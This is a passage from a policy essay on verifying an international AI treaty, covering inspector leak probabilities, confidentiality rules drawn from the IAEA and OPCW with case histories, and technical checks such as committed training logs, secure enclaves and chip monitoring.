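Suppose that each inspector has a 10 per cent chance of passing secrets home, whatever the others do. A larger team is then more likely to leak. For a team of two, the chance that both keep quiet is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, so the chance of a leak is 19 per cent. For a team of eight, the chance that everyone keeps quiet is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent, so the chance of a leak is 57 per cent.

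If each member of a team of *n* people independently has a 10 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. UNMOVIC's teams had eight inspectors on average and as many as 40, according to the Arms Control Association. For a team of 40, the chance of a leak would be over 98 per cent.

The 10 per cent figure is invented. If careful hiring reduced it to 1 per cent, a team of eight would leak only about 8 per cent of the time. But at any given level of honesty, adding people makes a leak more likely.

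Slanting a finding is different because one person usually cannot do it alone. Suppose instead that each inspector has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to clear a guilty company, and that a majority must agree. In a team of two, both would have to be willing, which has a 1 per cent chance. In a team of eight, at least five would have to be willing, which has about a 0.04 per cent chance, or one in 2,300.

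Both results depend on the inspectors acting independently. If five of the eight came from close allies and always acted together, the chance of a slanted finding would rise to 10 per cent, because one government's decision could supply the majority. The chance of a leak would fall to 34 per cent, because there would be four separate decisions to leak instead of eight. Drawing inspectors from eight countries therefore protects a finding only if their governments really differ.

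The calculation also treats all leaks as equally bad. An American company would worry more about a leak to China than one to Norway, although a Norwegian inspector could sell what he knew. The agency could let only two of the eight inspectors see the training code, which would bring the risk for that secret back down to 19 per cent. The other six would then have to rely on their colleagues' account of what the code contained.

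### Who could inspect an AI company?

Even if governments agreed on how large an inspection team should be, the agency might struggle to fill it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that international governance of frontier AI could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. That narrow focus makes the companies easy to find, but it again raises the non-frontier states' complaint that hiring on merit means hiring from those companies.

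UNMOVIC needed inspectors who had produced chemical or biological weapons in bulk, and the few people who had done so came from very few states. They had at least learned their trade in government programmes, many of which had closed, whereas a former AI researcher may still own shares in the company she is inspecting, or hope to return to it at many times a UN salary.

The nationality rule would make the shortage worse. If an AI treaty copied the OPCW's rule and the United States accused China of a secret training run, no American or Chinese citizen could join the team. The agency would lose access to many of the people most likely to recognise such a run. Yet the rule would admit a Canadian who had spent six years at OpenAI. An AI inspectorate would need a second rule about employers, covering former jobs, shares and promises of future work, and each restriction would leave fewer candidates.

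Belfield proposed building an International AI Agency gradually out of the network of national AI safety institutes, which would begin with evaluations and later try out audits and inspections of data centres. The institutes' testers are obvious recruits because they do not work for the companies. But the members he listed in 2024 were the United States, Britain, the EU's AI Office and eight other rich countries, most of them American allies, and did not include China. If the institutes only lent their staff, the agency would repeat UNSCOM's mistake, and Chinese officials would have good reason to think it served the United States and its allies. The agency would need to employ the testers itself and recruit Chinese testers too.

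Wasil and colleagues suggest that technical experts may be more willing to join an institution that does constructive work as well as policing. An agency that also did safety research might attract people who would never apply to be inspectors, and the research would help them keep up with a fast-changing field. But it might also make them collaborators of the companies they inspect, which would create a new conflict of interest.

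Training newcomers would widen the pool of potential inspectors more. Since the 1980s the IAEA has run a traineeship for young graduates from developing countries, and some of them have become inspectors. An AI agency could do the same with computer scientists from Kenya or Brazil who have never worked for a frontier company. They would need several years of training and access to powerful models. The agency would also have to keep updating their knowledge, because AI methods change so quickly that someone who left an AI company three years ago may not recognise its current ones. A chemist who understood nerve gas in 1990 could still recognise the equipment in 2002.

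The agency could also need fewer experts if it divided the work. Most countries have the engineers and accountants needed to count chips, read electricity meters and check that seals are unbroken. Only a few tasks, such as reading training code, require someone who has trained large models. UNMOVIC's teams had a similar mix. A few states supplied the weapons specialists, while people from other countries brought different skills and sometimes changed the specialists' judgements.

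This division solves the easier part of the shortage. If an inspection depended on one piece of code that only two members of the team could read, the other six could not tell whether those two were right. The team would look multinational, but its finding would come from two people who might have worked for the same company.

### What each group of states would gain

American and Chinese officials would gain the right to refuse an inspector they suspected, and the assurance that no other member of the team could easily slant the result. They would still have to let several foreigners into a data centre, so both would probably press for small teams and a generous right of refusal, the conditions under which a mixed team is weakest. The United States would also lose the advantages it had at UNSCOM, where it could lend staff and hear what they had learned. That loss may be acceptable if China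 has to follow the same rule, but a government that trusts only its own people may prefer the paired American and Chinese inspectors proposed in the MIRI draft.

The non-frontier states would benefit most from the rule that the agency must pay its own staff. Secondment favours countries that can afford to lend experts for free, and in 1997 the UN General Assembly restricted the use of free personnel after developing countries complained that rich states were filling UN posts this way. If the agency pays, a Kenyan engineer can apply even if her government could not have funded her. These states would benefit less from their own right of refusal, since few of them have a frontier data centre to inspect.

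A Kenyan inspector who obeyed a rule like Article 100 could not tell officials in Nairobi what she had seen. They would have to trust the agency's report partly because someone from their country had helped write it. If headquarters later softened the report, she could warn the officials only by breaking the rule, unless the agency let inspectors attach a dissent that member states could read.

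## Whether confidentiality rules and internal firewalls hold

A Kenyan inspector who tells officials in Nairobi nothing is doing what the inspected company needs her to do. The company has shown her things it hides from its own suppliers, and it wants them to stay secret after she goes home. An AI inspection could expose five kinds of information:

- Model weights. A thief who has them can run the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards.
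- Training code and data, which show how the company built the model. The data may include private or licensed material.
- Unpublished methods, such as a cheaper way to train a model on long tasks.
- Security weaknesses. An inspector who checks how a data centre protects its weights also learns how someone might steal them.
- Dangerous test results. If a tester gets a model to write working instructions for a nerve agent, her notes contain the instructions.

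Leaked instructions for making a nerve agent could harm anyone, while a leak of code mostly harms one company. Even a government that wanted inspectors to publish nearly everything would want those instructions kept secret.

Weights are easy to copy. DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up about 670 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and takes about nine minutes to send over a ten-gigabit connection. A company whose weights are stolen still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft, and it can never be sure that the thief has deleted every stolen copy.

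An inspector can carry a method out in her memory. Training code may run to thousands of pages, but the valuable part might be one sentence about the order in which the company presents problems to its model, and guards won't find that by searching her bag. The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) acknowledges that people can pick up information through their "mere presence" on a site.

Inspectors rarely need their own copy of the weights, since they can run tests on the company's machines. Keeping them away from the company's methods is harder, because they may have to read the code to tell whether a training run broke the rules. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that checks without enough restraint could expose sensitive information and centralise information and power. An agency that inspected every frontier company would hold notes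 on all of them, which would make it a more attractive target for spies than any one company.

### What the IAEA and the OPCW promise

Paragraph 5 of the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for safeguards agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons, requires the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". The agency may not pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person. The main exception allows it to give specific information to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it for safeguards work, but only as far as that work requires. This exception is large because the governors represent 35 governments.

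A state can also require the IAEA to examine especially sensitive design information within the state's borders, provided that inspectors can easily consult it again. An American nuclear company that wants this treatment for a document must give its reasons to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, which weighs the company's competitive position against the country's duty to cooperate. An AI company could similarly keep its training code in a locked reading room and let inspectors return to it.

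The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets more detailed rules for the chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW. Staff see confidential information only if they need it, and each job description sets out what its holder may see. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before the OPCW clears someone to read about its facilities. Inspectors may not record things they notice by accident, and their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and the duty not to disclose what they learned has no end date. Five years would usually be long enough for AI, because few training methods stay valuable that long.

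The OPCW classifies confidential information by how much harm a leak would do. Leaking "Restricted" information would damage someone's interests, leaking "Protected" information would cause substantial damage, and leaking "Highly Protected" information would cause serious damage. The state that supplies the information chooses the level. If the state doesn't choose one, inspectors apply the highest. A state may not use a label to hide a violation, and it can't keep a fact out of the preliminary findings if the inspectors still consider that fact relevant after consulting the state.

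Host states can also use managed access to limit what inspectors see during the visit. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers or ask the inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in some other way. Inspectors may have to change their clothes or leave a contaminated instrument behind, because dust from a plant can reveal what it makes.

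Managed access, which limits what inspectors can see, works less well in a data centre than in a chemical plant. A chemical company can switch off its computers and still let inspectors examine its pipes, tanks and waste. In a data centre, the evidence of a banned training run is on the same computers as the company's secrets, so covering the screens would also prevent most of the inspection. Managed access would still suit physical checks, such as counting chips, and a company could let inspectors choose which days of its records to read. But it helps little when inspectors have to understand the code.

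### Punishing someone who leaks

International officials usually have immunity from prosecution for their official acts. Without it, a government could arrest an inspector for finding something embarrassing. But immunity can also protect an inspector who sells a company's secrets.

The OPCW's director-general can discipline staff and, after a serious breach, waive their immunity. Under OPCW policy, the director-general should consider a waiver only if the leak has caused damage and an investigation has established who was responsible. A member state can then prosecute only if its laws allow it. If the leaker has moved to a country outside the convention, the OPCW can do little more than encourage that country to act.

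The OPCW's own penalties for former staff are a written censure, a ban on working there again and the loss of financial entitlements, such as provident fund benefits. These might worry a chemist who hopes for another UN job, but they would hardly deter an AI researcher whose next employer could offer her far more than she would lose.

A company whose secret leaks may never recover its losses. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff. A disputes commission can hear cases between a state and the OPCW, or between two states if both agree. A company has to persuade its government to bring a case. The commission's 20 members, four from each of five regions, first try mediation. If that fails, they write a non-binding report, although two states can agree in advance to binding arbitration.

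The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission was created in 1997, and nobody had used it by 2016 (OPCW, 2016). Eight years later it was still rehearsing with mock cases, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024). There may have been few serious leaks, or governments may have seen little point in a non-binding report. Members serve in a personal capacity, but in 2017 they elected Iran's ambassador to the OPCW as chair, and an American company might doubt that he could act independently of his government.

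An AI treaty could protect confidential information better by requiring every member to make leaking it a crime and by setting up a fund to compensate companies harmed by leaks. It should not let the host government decide when an inspector loses her immunity, because a host that disliked her findings could accuse her of leaking them. It would be safer to leave that decision to a small panel of judges from other countries.

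### From the inspectors' notes to the public

An information firewall can be understood as a chain of people, each of whom sees less than the one before. Suppose inspectors visit an American data centre to check whether a company has exceeded a limit on the computing power used in training. The agency could divide the information as follows.

| Who receives it | What they see | Who decides what they see | How they could contest a wrong conclusion |
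|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Computer records, chip counts and parts of the code | The host and the team leader, under managed access | Record what the host withheld, or attach a dissent |
| Analysts at headquarters | Notes and measurements, without the company's name where possible | The director | Send inspectors back to the originals at the site |
| Governing board | The finding, the method and the margin of error | The director, under rules the board has approved | Order a second team to repeat the check |
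| Public | A short summary | The board, with the host's consent | Challenge the published method, or compare the summary with other evidence |

If the finding is a measurement, the board can judge it fairly well without the raw data. The IAEA's inspectors report how much nuclear material a plant can't account for, along with the limits of accuracy. An AI agency could similarly report that a training run used between 0.8 and 1.1 times the permitted computation. A board member who had never seen the company's records could tell that this range doesn't prove a violation, and ask for a better measurement.

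The board would find it much harder to judge a finding about code. If two inspectors say that a program is an ordinary search engine and not a banned training method, there is no margin of error for the governor to question, so he needs someone he trusts to read the program. The treaty could let the board appoint a few reviewers in advance, including some from non-frontier states. They would read the originals on the company's premises, under the inspectors' secrecy rules, and tell the board only whether the evidence supports the finding. Each additional reviewer might leak, so the board should use them only in serious disputes.

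The accused state is in a better position, because it already has its own records. Under the IAEA's model agreement, it can ask the board to consider a question about how the agreement applies, and can take part in the discussion. Many other disputes can go to three arbitrators, whose decision is binding. But the state can't use arbitration to challenge the board's finding that the agency is unable to verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. This finding is the most likely to lead to sanctions, yet even a state with all the evidence may be unable to present it to anyone outside the board.

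The analysts' conclusion should go to the board in their own words, with any dissent attached, so that a director cannot soften it on the way. The director could add a comment but not edit the text.

### The Russian operation against the OPCW

In October 2018 the Dutch government announced that it had caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague that April. They had parked a hired car beside the building, with equipment in the boot for breaking into wireless networks. Dutch officials showed photographs of the equipment and said they had stopped the operation and then expelled the men. Russia denied the accusation and called the visit routine.

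The Dutch had strong evidence of an attempted break-in, but not of a successful theft. At the time, the OPCW was working on two cases in which Russia had an interest: the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England and a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. Russia had a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council and was entitled to the information that council members receive, but it evidently wanted more.

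Secrecy agreements don't protect against outside hackers. A firewall can help if the agency stores different companies' secrets on separate systems, so that a hacker who gets into one learns nothing about the others. The best protection for an AI agency would be to keep very little sensitive information at headquarters.

### The Douma documents

The Douma leak came from people who had worked for the OPCW. The attack in April 2018 killed dozens of people. In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding team reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Two months later a website that had criticised the report published an engineering assessment by an OPCW inspector. He thought the two gas cylinders at the site had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. This supported Syria and Russia's claim that rebels had staged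 the attack.

The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) is based on interviews with 29 people and a review of emails and other electronic evidence. It found that the inspector, whom it calls Inspector A, had given university professors a USB drive that he said held only public information but that contained Highly Protected documents and images. He had also shown his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. A former colleague, Inspector B, had kept discussing Highly Protected information with staff after he left the organisation.

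The investigators could not establish who had given the assessment to the website, so the claim that either man published it remains unproven. Both men refused to cooperate. The inquiry did not deal with the email and five documents that WikiLeaks published in November and December 2019. Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* examines their contents. The finding that both men mishandled secrets is well supported, although the director-general had put his own deputy in charge of the outside investigators.

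According to the Daily Herald, Fernando Arias, the director-general, said the two were "not whistle-blowers" but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. A former inspector told an informal meeting of the Security Council in January 2020 that by the time the team issued its interim report in July 2018, it had "serious misgivings" about whether a chemical attack had happened (United Nations, 2020). But the OPCW's inquiry found that Inspector B had confirmed in writing that he and the other drafters agreed with that report.

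The firewall made this argument harder to settle. Inspector A had not seen the witness interviews, the laboratory results or the work of three outside engineering experts, so the OPCW could say he had reached his conclusion on partial evidence. Outsiders had not seen all of it either, so they could not tell whether it answered his objections. A note from the Syrian Mission to the OPCW (2020) records that in April 2020 Syria, the accused state, sent the OPCW a list of formal questions about the inquiry and asked it to publish them.

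A separate OPCW team reinvestigated the attack and in January 2023 found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people. That finding makes Inspector A's explanation much less likely, although anyone who distrusted the OPCW could object that it had checked its own work.

After the leak, the OPCW promised more training, a review of its rules and a yearly declaration by staff that they understood their duties. These steps might stop a careless leak, but Inspector A apparently believed that his superiors had ignored an important finding. An AI inspector who felt the same way about a dangerous model would have a stronger motive to go public. The agency could give her a better option by letting her send a technical dissent to reviewers who had seen all the evidence and did not work for the director. The board would receive their answer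 with the finding.

### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

In June 2025 Iran began publishing documents that it said its spies had taken from Israel. The main allegation, according to Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*, came from unnamed sources who told an Iranian news agency that someone had secretly passed Iran's classified communications with the IAEA to Israel. The allegation became far more serious when Israel attacked Iran the day after the first batch appeared.

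The first documents did not prove that Rafael Grossi had collaborated with Israel. According to Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025), they included records of meetings between Grossi and Israel's representative to the agency, and a request for an urgent meeting in May 2016. Grossi was Argentina's ambassador in Vienna in 2016, and ambassadors to the same organisation meet routinely. He did not become the IAEA's director-general until 2019. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) also found no concrete evidence in the documents, though Israel Hayom is an Israeli newspaper and not a neutral source.

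Iran's intelligence minister also alleged that Israel had spied on the agency, according to Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*. If that is true, Israel could have obtained Iranian secrets without help from Grossi or anyone else on the staff.

Grossi called the claim that his agency had helped Israel choose targets "lies", according to The Jerusalem Post. He pointed out that the sites Israel attacked, and much of what went on inside them, were already public knowledge. That is a good answer about the location of a large enrichment plant, but it doesn't rule out a leak of more detailed information, and it is hard to see how any agency could prove that no one had leaked any.

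In a confidential report to member states on 31 May 2025, the IAEA said it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly sensitive agency documents several years earlier, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). A formal agency finding carries more weight than a claim by unnamed sources, but outsiders can't examine the evidence.

Israel could learn some of what the inspectors knew without spying, because it is a member of the IAEA and the agency circulates its confidential reports on Iran to member states. Those reports also reach journalists quickly. According to OPB's *Iranian FM stresses cooperation after watchdog report on rising uranium stockpile* (2025), the Associated Press saw one about Iran's uranium stockpile on the same Saturday that the agency circulated its report on the stolen documents. An AI treaty would need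 to assume that anything sent to every member will reach the press within days.

The same openness let Iran reply. On 3 June the IAEA sent every member its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which contained Iran's comments on the director-general's report. A state accused by an AI agency should have the same right, since circulating a reply takes the agency almost no effort.

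Unproven accusations can still do damage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Iran was still keeping IAEA inspectors out of its enrichment sites a year after the war, although Grossi insisted that inspections would happen. Even if Iran had fully trusted the agency, the bombing would have given it reasons to refuse inspections.

### Who has to rely on a summary

Confidentiality rules give the United States and China control over what leaves a site, a legal promise of secrecy and some notice of who will read their companies' secrets. Both governments would still have to accept that an inspector may remember a method and that nobody may compensate for the damage if she repeats it. They would therefore be wise to insist that weights and code stay in the building. A rival with a seat on the agency's board could still learn other details. The MIRI draft gives both governments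 everything, so it would do little to reassure their companies.

Confidentiality rules help protect non-frontier states from leaked weights and nerve agent recipes, but they also limit what those states can see. If the agency clears an American model, Laos may receive only a two-page statement that the model met the standard. Laotian officials need the margin of error, any dissent and a reviewer they helped to choose more than they need the raw data, which few of them could analyse.

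Wasil and colleagues expect states to allow more openness in AI agreements when they think the risks are more serious. After a major accident, American and Chinese officials might let many more people read a company's records, though a country like Laos would prefer that they do so before an accident happens.

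## Whether technical checks can verify without exposing proprietary data

Confidentiality rules require an inspector to keep quiet about a company's code, while a technical check tries to answer her question without showing her the code, so that she can't leak it. Suppose a treaty bans training on the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses. The inspector could read the training data herself, or she could let a program search it and display either "found" or "not found". If she sees only that result, it matters much less whether she is loyal, careless or corrupt, and much more who wrote the program and who built the computer it runs on.

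### Red and green lights for plutonium

A country dismantling nuclear warheads may want to prove that a sealed canister holds weapons plutonium without revealing the exact mass and composition, which could help someone else design a bomb. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to find out whether the agency could monitor such material. They settled on an information barrier, a closed system in which detectors measure the canister and a computer compares the measurements with agreed thresholds. The inspector sees only coloured lights. *Information barriers and authentication* requires that such a system release no secrets and that the inspector have good reason to believe the lights match the contents.

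Russian scientists at Sarov built a system of this kind, the AVNG, and demonstrated it to American observers in June 2009. One light showed whether the canister contained plutonium, one whether it held more than 2 kilograms, and one whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapons material. A canister with 3.5 kilograms at a ratio of 0.07 turned all three lights green. *AVNG System Demonstration* reports that the lights were correct in every measurement, including one of a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but held no plutonium. When someone opened a door during a secret measurement, the system shut down. The paper doesn't report measuring a fourth plutonium sample, which would have been the hardest to judge because its mass of 2 kilograms and ratio of 0.10 were right at the thresholds.

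The Americans followed the measurements by telephone from outside the room and watched a video of them each afternoon. To make sure the video was new, they gave the Russians an unpredictable object each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it on screen.

The AVNG also had an open mode, which showed the full measurements of samples that weren't secret. A dishonest builder could have made the system work properly only in that mode. To rule this out, the designers used two computers and made sure the one taking the measurements could not receive information about which mode was in use. In *AVNG Authentication Features*, Thron, MacArthur and colleagues still concluded that such precautions add confidence but don't produce certainty.

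Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if inspectors can ask often enough. Suppose they measure whether a secret ratio is above a threshold. If they could choose a new threshold each time to halve the possible range, ten measurements would narrow the ratio to about a thousandth of the original range. A treaty therefore has to fix the question in advance and limit how often inspectors may ask it.

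Britain and Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, began developing another information barrier in 2007. They tested it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, then modified it to improve its accuracy. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper by the two countries, calls the device a research tool that would be challenging to use in practice.

A device that has not been tampered with can still give a false answer if the host controls everything around it. This problem arose in a 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons site. Norwegians played the inspectors, and their British hosts would not give them plans of the building or explain how the container was made. The inspectors could not tell whether the hosts might "spoof" the measurement, so they never settled on a way to inspect.

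The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002. New governments in Washington and Moscow declared it a success and left each state to negotiate an agreement with the IAEA, but no such talks took place, according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a summary by the Vienna research centre VCDNP of a seminar with two former IAEA officials. The initiative's participants had not worked out how one side could gain confidence in a device without reducing the other side's confidence in it.

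### Sixty checks on a training run

Researchers have proposed several AI counterparts to the information barrier.

| Check | What the inspector learns | What stays hidden | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to training records | Whether the developer has altered its records since a given date | The records | Established cryptography, but new to large training runs |
| Re-running random segments | Whether parts of the run happened as recorded | Nearly everything, but only if the re-run takes place in a sealed facility | Research schemes; the facility is a proposal |
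| Secure enclave | A model's score on an agreed test | The weights and the test questions | Pilots, including one with a commercial model |
| Chip monitoring | Whether the declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Code and weights, in the least intrusive versions | Mostly designs and early prototypes |

In a cryptographic commitment, the developer puts its training log through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and gives the string to the inspectors. They can't read the log from the string, but changing a single number in the log would produce a different string. The developer therefore can't rewrite the log undetected after it learns which part the inspectors want to see.

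*SciCheck* (2026) uses commitments to check a training run in four steps:

1. The developer divides the run into segments. For each one it records the state of the model at the start, the data it used and the weights at the end.
2. It commits to these records.
3. A random draw then selects the segments to check.
4. The inspectors restore the model to the start of each selected segment, repeat the training on the same data and compare the result with the recorded weights.

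Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and 5 per cent of them are false, because the developer trained on banned data and recorded something else. If inspectors repeat 60 segments chosen at random, the chance that all 60 are true is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent, so they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment. They would have to repeat only 0.6 per cent of the run, and the same 60 checks would work about as well on a run ten times as long.

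Small violations are much harder to find. If only 1 per cent of the segments were false, 60 checks would have a 45 per cent chance of finding one, and the inspectors would need 299 checks to get back to 95 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the log is complete. A developer could do the banned training on other computers and never log it. Every logged segment would then be accurate, so no number of checks of the log would reveal the violation.

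The draw must also be random, so that the developer can't falsify only the segments it expects nobody to check. *SciCheck* suggests taking the random numbers from something that doesn't yet exist when the developer makes its commitment, such as the next block of a public blockchain. Two rival governments could instead each submit a sealed number, then open both and add them. Either method also stops a corrupt inspector from choosing the segments or telling the developer in advance which ones will be checked.

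Inspectors also have to tell true segments from false ones when they re-run them. Chips can round numbers slightly differently, so re-running a true segment may not reproduce the record exactly, and inspectors have to allow some difference. If they allow so much that they recognise only half of the false segments, their chance of catching the developer in the first example falls from 95 to 78 per cent. If they allow so little that 1 per cent of true segments fail, an innocent developer has a 45 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 60 checks. Whoever sets the tolerance can therefore bias the finding, so the treaty should set it before anyone is accused. Baker and colleagues add that a developer might fake records of training it never did, which inspectors would need further tests to detect.

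Sampling keeps most of the log closed, but it can still expose secrets because each opened segment contains a complete copy of the model at that moment, which is what a thief would most want. *OVIG* (2026), a similar scheme, assumes that the training task is public, a condition frontier companies would not accept. *Training Witnesses* (2026) reduces the record of each step to short fingerprints of the weights and data, which keeps the transcript manageable, but anyone repeating a segment still needs the full model.

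The re-run would therefore have to take place in a sealed facility. In a design by Baker and colleagues, the inspectors supply and run the computers, while the host controls the room around them. The host can block radio signals, search people as they leave and limit how much information goes out. Neither side has to trust the other's guards, but each would have to satisfy itself that the whole building is secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls shared infrastructure of this kind "a tall order".

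### Testing a model its owner won't reveal

A company that wants an outsider to test its model usually has to send the model to the tester or let the tester's questions pass through its own computers. A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer's hardware, is meant to avoid both. It runs only a program both sides have approved, shields the data from the computer's owner and signs the result. The company sends in its model, the tester sends in the questions, and only the agreed result comes out.

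OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried a check designed to protect proprietary data in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used nothing secret. The public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of public biology data stood in for the institute's questions. The whole exercise took 28 minutes, most of it spent preparing and approving the test, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds.

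In a later pilot, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and then Singapore's AI safety institute used unpublished questions to test a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. OpenMined is describing its own software, and Flash-Lite is a small model whose theft would have harmed Google far less than the theft of its best one. But the pilot showed that a company and a foreign government's testers could agree on a procedure that protected both.

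The enclaves were in Google's own cloud, so Singapore's testers relied on hardware that Google operated to keep their questions from Google. That may be reasonable in a pilot, but the Chinese government would be unlikely to accept it in a dispute over an American model.

Current enclaves may also be too weak to keep out a determined government. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such security technologies made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in a chip after manufacture, and replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

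Inspectors also need to know that the model a company releases is the one they tested. The company could commit to its weights during the test, and inspectors could check later answers against that commitment. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to do this with little computation. The checker follows a random path through the model's calculation, from the answer back to the question, and tests whether each step fits the committed weights. The method assumes that the original commitment was correct and that the model's architecture isn't secret, but some companies keep theirs secret.

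Hiding the questions creates a fairness problem. If Google's model had failed, Google could not have checked whether the questions were reasonable. A few reviewers bound by secrecy could check them on its behalf, but that would bring back some of the dependence on people that the enclave was meant to remove.

### Monitoring chips from outside

Chip monitoring is meant to test whether a developer's log is complete, which re-running the logged work can't do. Inspectors would add up the work the developer declares and compare it with what its chips could have done. If the declared training should have taken 40 days and the chips were busy for 60, the developer would have to explain the other 20.

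Power meters reveal the least proprietary data. They might show that chips used more electricity than the declared work required, without recording any code, but a small secret project could fall within their margin of error. Network taps, which copy a sample of the data passing between chips, would give stronger evidence but expose more. Baker and colleagues propose that secured computers analyse those copies, so that inspectors see only the conclusion. Security features built into the chips could record the most, but inspectors would then be relying on the developer's own hardware.

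Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler measure that needs no access to code. The chips in a group of 128, for example, could have fast connections to each other but only a very slow connection to everything outside the group. The slow connection could carry text answers to users, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train one model across many groups. An inspector could check the cables without learning what the model does. The measure would limit large training runs, such as those the MIRI draft would ban, but it would not show what the chips in each group were doing.

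Some designs would go further and make a chip stop working unless it regularly receives a licence, which would turn a check into a means of control. If American officials issued the licences, they could switch off a Kenyan data centre as abruptly as their order in June cut off Anthropic's customers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action, or letting the chip's owner issue its own licences while inspectors watch. A body worried about capture should prefer the second arrangement, because it gives inspectors information without letting any outsider shut down the chip.

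Most of this equipment isn't ready. In a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues expected that technical checks could be evaded until researchers had made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart thought that most of the methods they examined needed years of development. They thought inspectors could make up for some of that with more physical access, which would also expose more secrets.

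### Who builds the equipment?

The host of a monitoring device fears that it will leak data, and the inspector fears that it will give false reports. If China supplied the device for an American data centre, American officials would suspect a hidden transmitter. If the United States supplied it, Chinese officials would suspect that it always reported compliance. Non-frontier states would have to worry about both problems, since they make few of the advanced chips that such equipment may need.

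The usual solution is for both sides to develop the inspection device together. The American observers at Sarov knew the AVNG's parts and plans because the United States and Russia had worked on the specifications together for years. Norway helped design the British device even though it could not see inside a British warhead. Kenya or Brazil could similarly help design a monitoring box without seeing an American company's code, but it would need engineers who could detect deception.

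Governments could also choose devices at random to dismantle and check for tampering. Suppose a factory makes 20 identical boxes, the United States and China each take five to dismantle, and data centres use the other ten. If someone had tampered with four of the 20, the ten dismantled boxes would include at least one of them about 96 per cent of the time. This works only if the engineers can recognise tampering. A flaw in the shared design would be in every box, and all 20 would look normal. Governments should also choose the boxes before use, because a host may not let one leave after it has handled secret data. Inspectors then have to be sure nobody swaps or alters the remaining boxes, a task that Norway and the United Kingdom found elaborate and time-consuming.

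Publishing the design would let governments outside the project look for flaws. This is easiest when the equipment is simple. The British and Norwegian device was portable, ran on batteries and used standard electronic parts, and its builders wrote the software in two ways to see which was easier to check. By contrast, Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and the company has strong commercial reasons to keep its design secret. An AI agency would do better to rely on simple monitors separate from the chips wherever it can, even if they reveal less than the chips could.

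None of this prevents suspicion once an inspection is under way. The United States and Britain, which are close allies, rehearsed dismantling a warhead in 2010 and 2011. The exercise showed how easily participants could lose confidence in the process, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

### What counts as a pass

An enclave could report that a model correctly answered 62 of 100 questions about growing a dangerous virus. Someone would still have to decide whether that score indicates danger, whether the questions were good, and whether the answers would help a person who already has a laboratory. The AVNG's builders could design around a threshold of 2 kilograms of plutonium because physicists understand the material. Few thresholds in the study of AI risks are as well founded. A limit on computing power has the same problem,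 since a check may prove that a company obeyed the limit without showing that its model is safe.

Technical checks therefore move the opportunity for capture to an earlier stage, since an official who can no longer alter a result may still be able to choose the test. If the agency adopted the English-only test that missed GPT-4's failures in Zulu, the enclave would run it correctly and sign the misleading result. The experts who write the tests and set the pass marks would need the same protection from governments and companies as the inspectors.

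### What each side would still take on trust

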